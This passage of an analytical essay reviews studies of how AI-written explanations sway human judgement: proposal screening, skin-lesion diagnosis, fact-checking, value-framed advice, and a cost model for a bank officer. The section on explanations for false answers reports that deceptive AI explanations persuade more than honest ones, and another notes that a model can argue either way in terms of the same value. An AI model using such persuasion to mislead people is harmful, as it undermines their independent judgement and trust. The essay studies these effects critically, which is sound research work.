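The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of fluency, because the neutral narratives gave people reasons and a delay as well as prose. To do so, the bank could write one set of sound reasons and one set of flawed reasons for each prediction, and present each set in two formats, a plain list and polished prose. If fluency itself persuades, people should agree more with both sets when they read them as polished prose. If prose helps people follow the argument, they should agree more with the sound reasons and less with the flawed ones.

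### Screening proposals for an innovation challenge

The officer's work involves judgement as well as facts, and prose may matter more when there are fewer facts to check. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), using a real competition, MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 proposals should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail recommendation, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these conditions, chosen at random.

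Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those without. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, including a rationale did not change how often screeners agreed. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it included a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

This fits the argument that people lean on an explanation when they can't verify the answer. However, following a rationale on a matter of judgement is not necessarily a mistake, because the rationale may raise a good point. A better test is whether decisions improved. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports on 3,002 decisions by the same 228 people. Rationales increased compliance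 but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone.

The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than screeners without AI. The 2025 conference paper reports that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without AI, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the newest version finds an improvement only for recommendations without rationales. According to Wright, that version also finds that rationales led screeners to reject more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced, and to make fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice.

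Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the newest version, adds that the panel had four members and that rationales also reduced the opposite error, advancing proposals the panel would have rejected. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time with or without rationales, compared with 54% when they did not see its recommendation, so the rationales seem to have mattered mainly for particular recommendations, especially rejections. An "error" here means disagreement with the four panel members, since nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded.

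Lane and colleagues conclude that screeners used a rationale's persuasiveness and consistency as a shortcut. But the experiment randomised whether a rationale appeared, not how persuasive it was. GPT-4 may write more persuasively about proposals with obvious weaknesses, which screeners would have rejected anyway. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, screeners who clicked the mouse more overrode it more often, particularly if they had a rationale. It is also unclear whether clicking helped them find errors or they clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

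DHInsights (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images with the help of AI predictions. The study also tested explanations of these predictions, including text from a language model. In some situations, adding explanations did more harm than good.

### Explanations for false answers

A language model can also generate an explanation for an answer that its operator knows to be false. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered misinformation experiment on how such explanations affect people's beliefs, with 23,840 observations from 1,192 people. Deceptive verdicts were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

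The comparison with unexplained verdicts is the more informative result, because the AI deceived people in both conditions and the only difference was whether it explained its verdict. Honest and deceptive explanations push people towards different conclusions, so their effects also depend on what people believed beforehand. An honest explanation of a true claim cannot make someone who already accepts it much more convinced, but a deceptive explanation could change her belief much more.

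A smaller study, *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way, since misleading advice slightly improved people's accuracy. Its 98 participants judged 40 claims as true or false and could ask for advice after giving a first answer. The researchers wrote the advice themselves in eight rhetorical patterns: stating the key evidence directly, leading the reader through a step-by-step argument, asking questions about missing evidence, offering a competing interpretation, adding loosely related context, leaving out key information, including absurd statements to provoke distrust, and deliberately misleading the reader.

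Accuracy improved most with the step-by-step argument and the direct statement. The researchers suggest that people who noticed unreliable advice examined the claim itself more closely. Participants may also have learned which advisers to doubt, because each pattern had its own animal picture and they found out after every claim whether they were right. Someone who reads a single misleading explanation online usually has neither an identifying picture nor this feedback.

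The ranking of the patterns is preliminary because each pattern was tested on a different set of five claims. A pattern may have seemed helpful only because people were ready to change their minds about its claims. As with the cognitive forcing designs, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, since their favourite pattern, the one with loosely related context, was not among those that improved accuracy most.

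### Agreeing with the answer and agreeing with the reasons

An explanation can also appeal to someone because it mentions something they care about. The officer might agree that the shopkeeper should get the loan but dislike the model's reason, that small loans are profitable. Or she might care about his family's welfare, which the model cites, but reject its conclusion that the family would be safer without more debt. If researchers record only whether she accepts the advice, they cannot tell these reactions apart.

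*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varied recommendations and the reasons for them separately by giving 121 people advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. A questionnaire first measured each person's values. For a participant who put family first, one adviser recommended turning down the promotion because being present for their children matters. A second recommended turning it down because that would leave them free for a bigger offer later. A third recommended taking it because the money would help them care for their children.

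| Adviser | Chosen as the one to ask |
|---|---|
| Shares the person's values but recommends the opposite decision | 40% |
| Shares the person's values and recommends the decision they favour | 31% |
| Recommends that decision for other reasons | 29% |

When two advisers both recommended the decision that fitted a person's values, whether their reasons also fitted made no detectable difference to which adviser the person preferred. People seemed to like an alternative put in terms they could accept. This preference faded when they chose advisers for new tasks, and many then wanted no adviser. When the adviser would only be consulted, 12% declined to choose one, compared with 38% when it would act on their behalf.

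However, the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which decision each participant favoured and never asked what they would do, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have matched what participants wanted. Participants also chose whom to ask but did not have to follow the advice, so the experiment measures the appeal of an explanation and not its effect on decisions.

The materials still show a problem with judging advice by its reasons, because a language model can use the same value to justify opposite decisions. For each dilemma, the researchers used a language model to write four replies, justifying each of the two decisions with each of the two competing values. They kept only dilemmas for which human readers could reliably identify both the decision and the value. If a model were told that the officer cares about families, it could therefore argue for or against the loan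 in those terms, and her sympathy with the argument would be little evidence of whether the shopkeeper will repay.

### Prose and the evidence behind it

Prose explanations may be less of a problem when people can easily look at the evidence themselves. In the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each judged eight claims, and either used an AI's verdict or chose to do more research. They could open two documents behind each verdict with a click, without leaving the page. One group saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, another also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

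| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

People given prose explanations opened fewer documents, but they did not rely on wrong verdicts significantly more often. Some may have got what they needed from the explanations, which summarised or quoted the documents. Others could check when something looked odd, and one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations. In studies that offered links to outside sources instead, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them.

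People who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the evidence less (correlations of 0.26 and −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust came first, so the correlation doesn't show that reading evidence lowers trust. The paper's figures on trust also conflict. Trust correlates positively with use of the AI's verdict across all participants but negatively within each of the three groups. That is hardly possible unless the groups differed greatly in trust, and the researchers found no such difference. A reversed scale in one of the analyses might explain the conflict.

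People may also judge evidence by its surface features. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language. These participants found statistics especially credible, although false documents can also contain statistics.

### When persuasion helps and when it does harm

If a model is usually right, one might say, it does no harm for fluent prose to make the officer follow it more often. Whether this is true depends on four things besides the model's accuracy. Let *p* be the share of its recommendations that are right. Persuasion raises her acceptance of right recommendations by *h* and of wrong ones by *f*. The bank gains *G* when she accepts a right recommendation she would otherwise have rejected, and loses *L* when she accepts a wrong one. Persuasion pays if

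*p* × *h* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*

If the model is right 90% of the time, persuasion works equally well for right and wrong advice, and both errors are equally harmful, the gains are nine times the losses, and the objection is correct. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment with used cars, where the AI was right 75% of the time, explanations raised acceptance of right advice by 4.7 percentage points and of wrong advice by 2.3. If those estimates are accurate, the explanations were worthwhile unless the harm from accepting wrong advice is more than about six times the benefit from accepting right advice.

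Overall accuracy can mislead, however, if prose explanations mainly make people reject more cases, as they seem to have done in the innovation challenge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, and the model recommends rejecting 100 applicants, of whom 40 would default and 60 would repay. Its recommendations are right for 93% of all applicants, but for only 40% of those it recommends rejecting.

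Whether the bank should want its officers to follow more of these rejections depends on the cost of each error. The table compares the bank's costs with invented costs for an innovation challenge, assuming persuasion works equally well for right and wrong recommendations.

| | Bank loan | Innovation challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a bad case | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of rejecting a good case | 1 | 10 |
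| Share of rejections that must be right for persuasion to pay | 17% | 91% |

When 40% of rejections are right, persuasion would save the bank money but make the challenge lose some of its best proposals. Advancing a weak proposal only takes up reviewers' time in the next round, whereas rejecting a strong one may lose it for good. Okoone reports that the researchers draw a similar distinction and consider persuasive explanations better suited to fraud detection or compliance checks, where caution matters more.

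*When is using AI the rational choice* (2025) finds that when explanations push simulated users into accepting wrong advice, using the AI can become worse than not using it, even if it clearly improves outcomes in other cases. The simulation assumes that explanations have this effect and does not measure how often it occurs.

Even when persuading the officer helps, the bank can get the same benefit more safely by telling her how often the model's approvals and rejections have each turned out to be right, and updating those figures when the model gets worse. A language model's explanations would remain convincing, so she could not tell from them that anything had changed.
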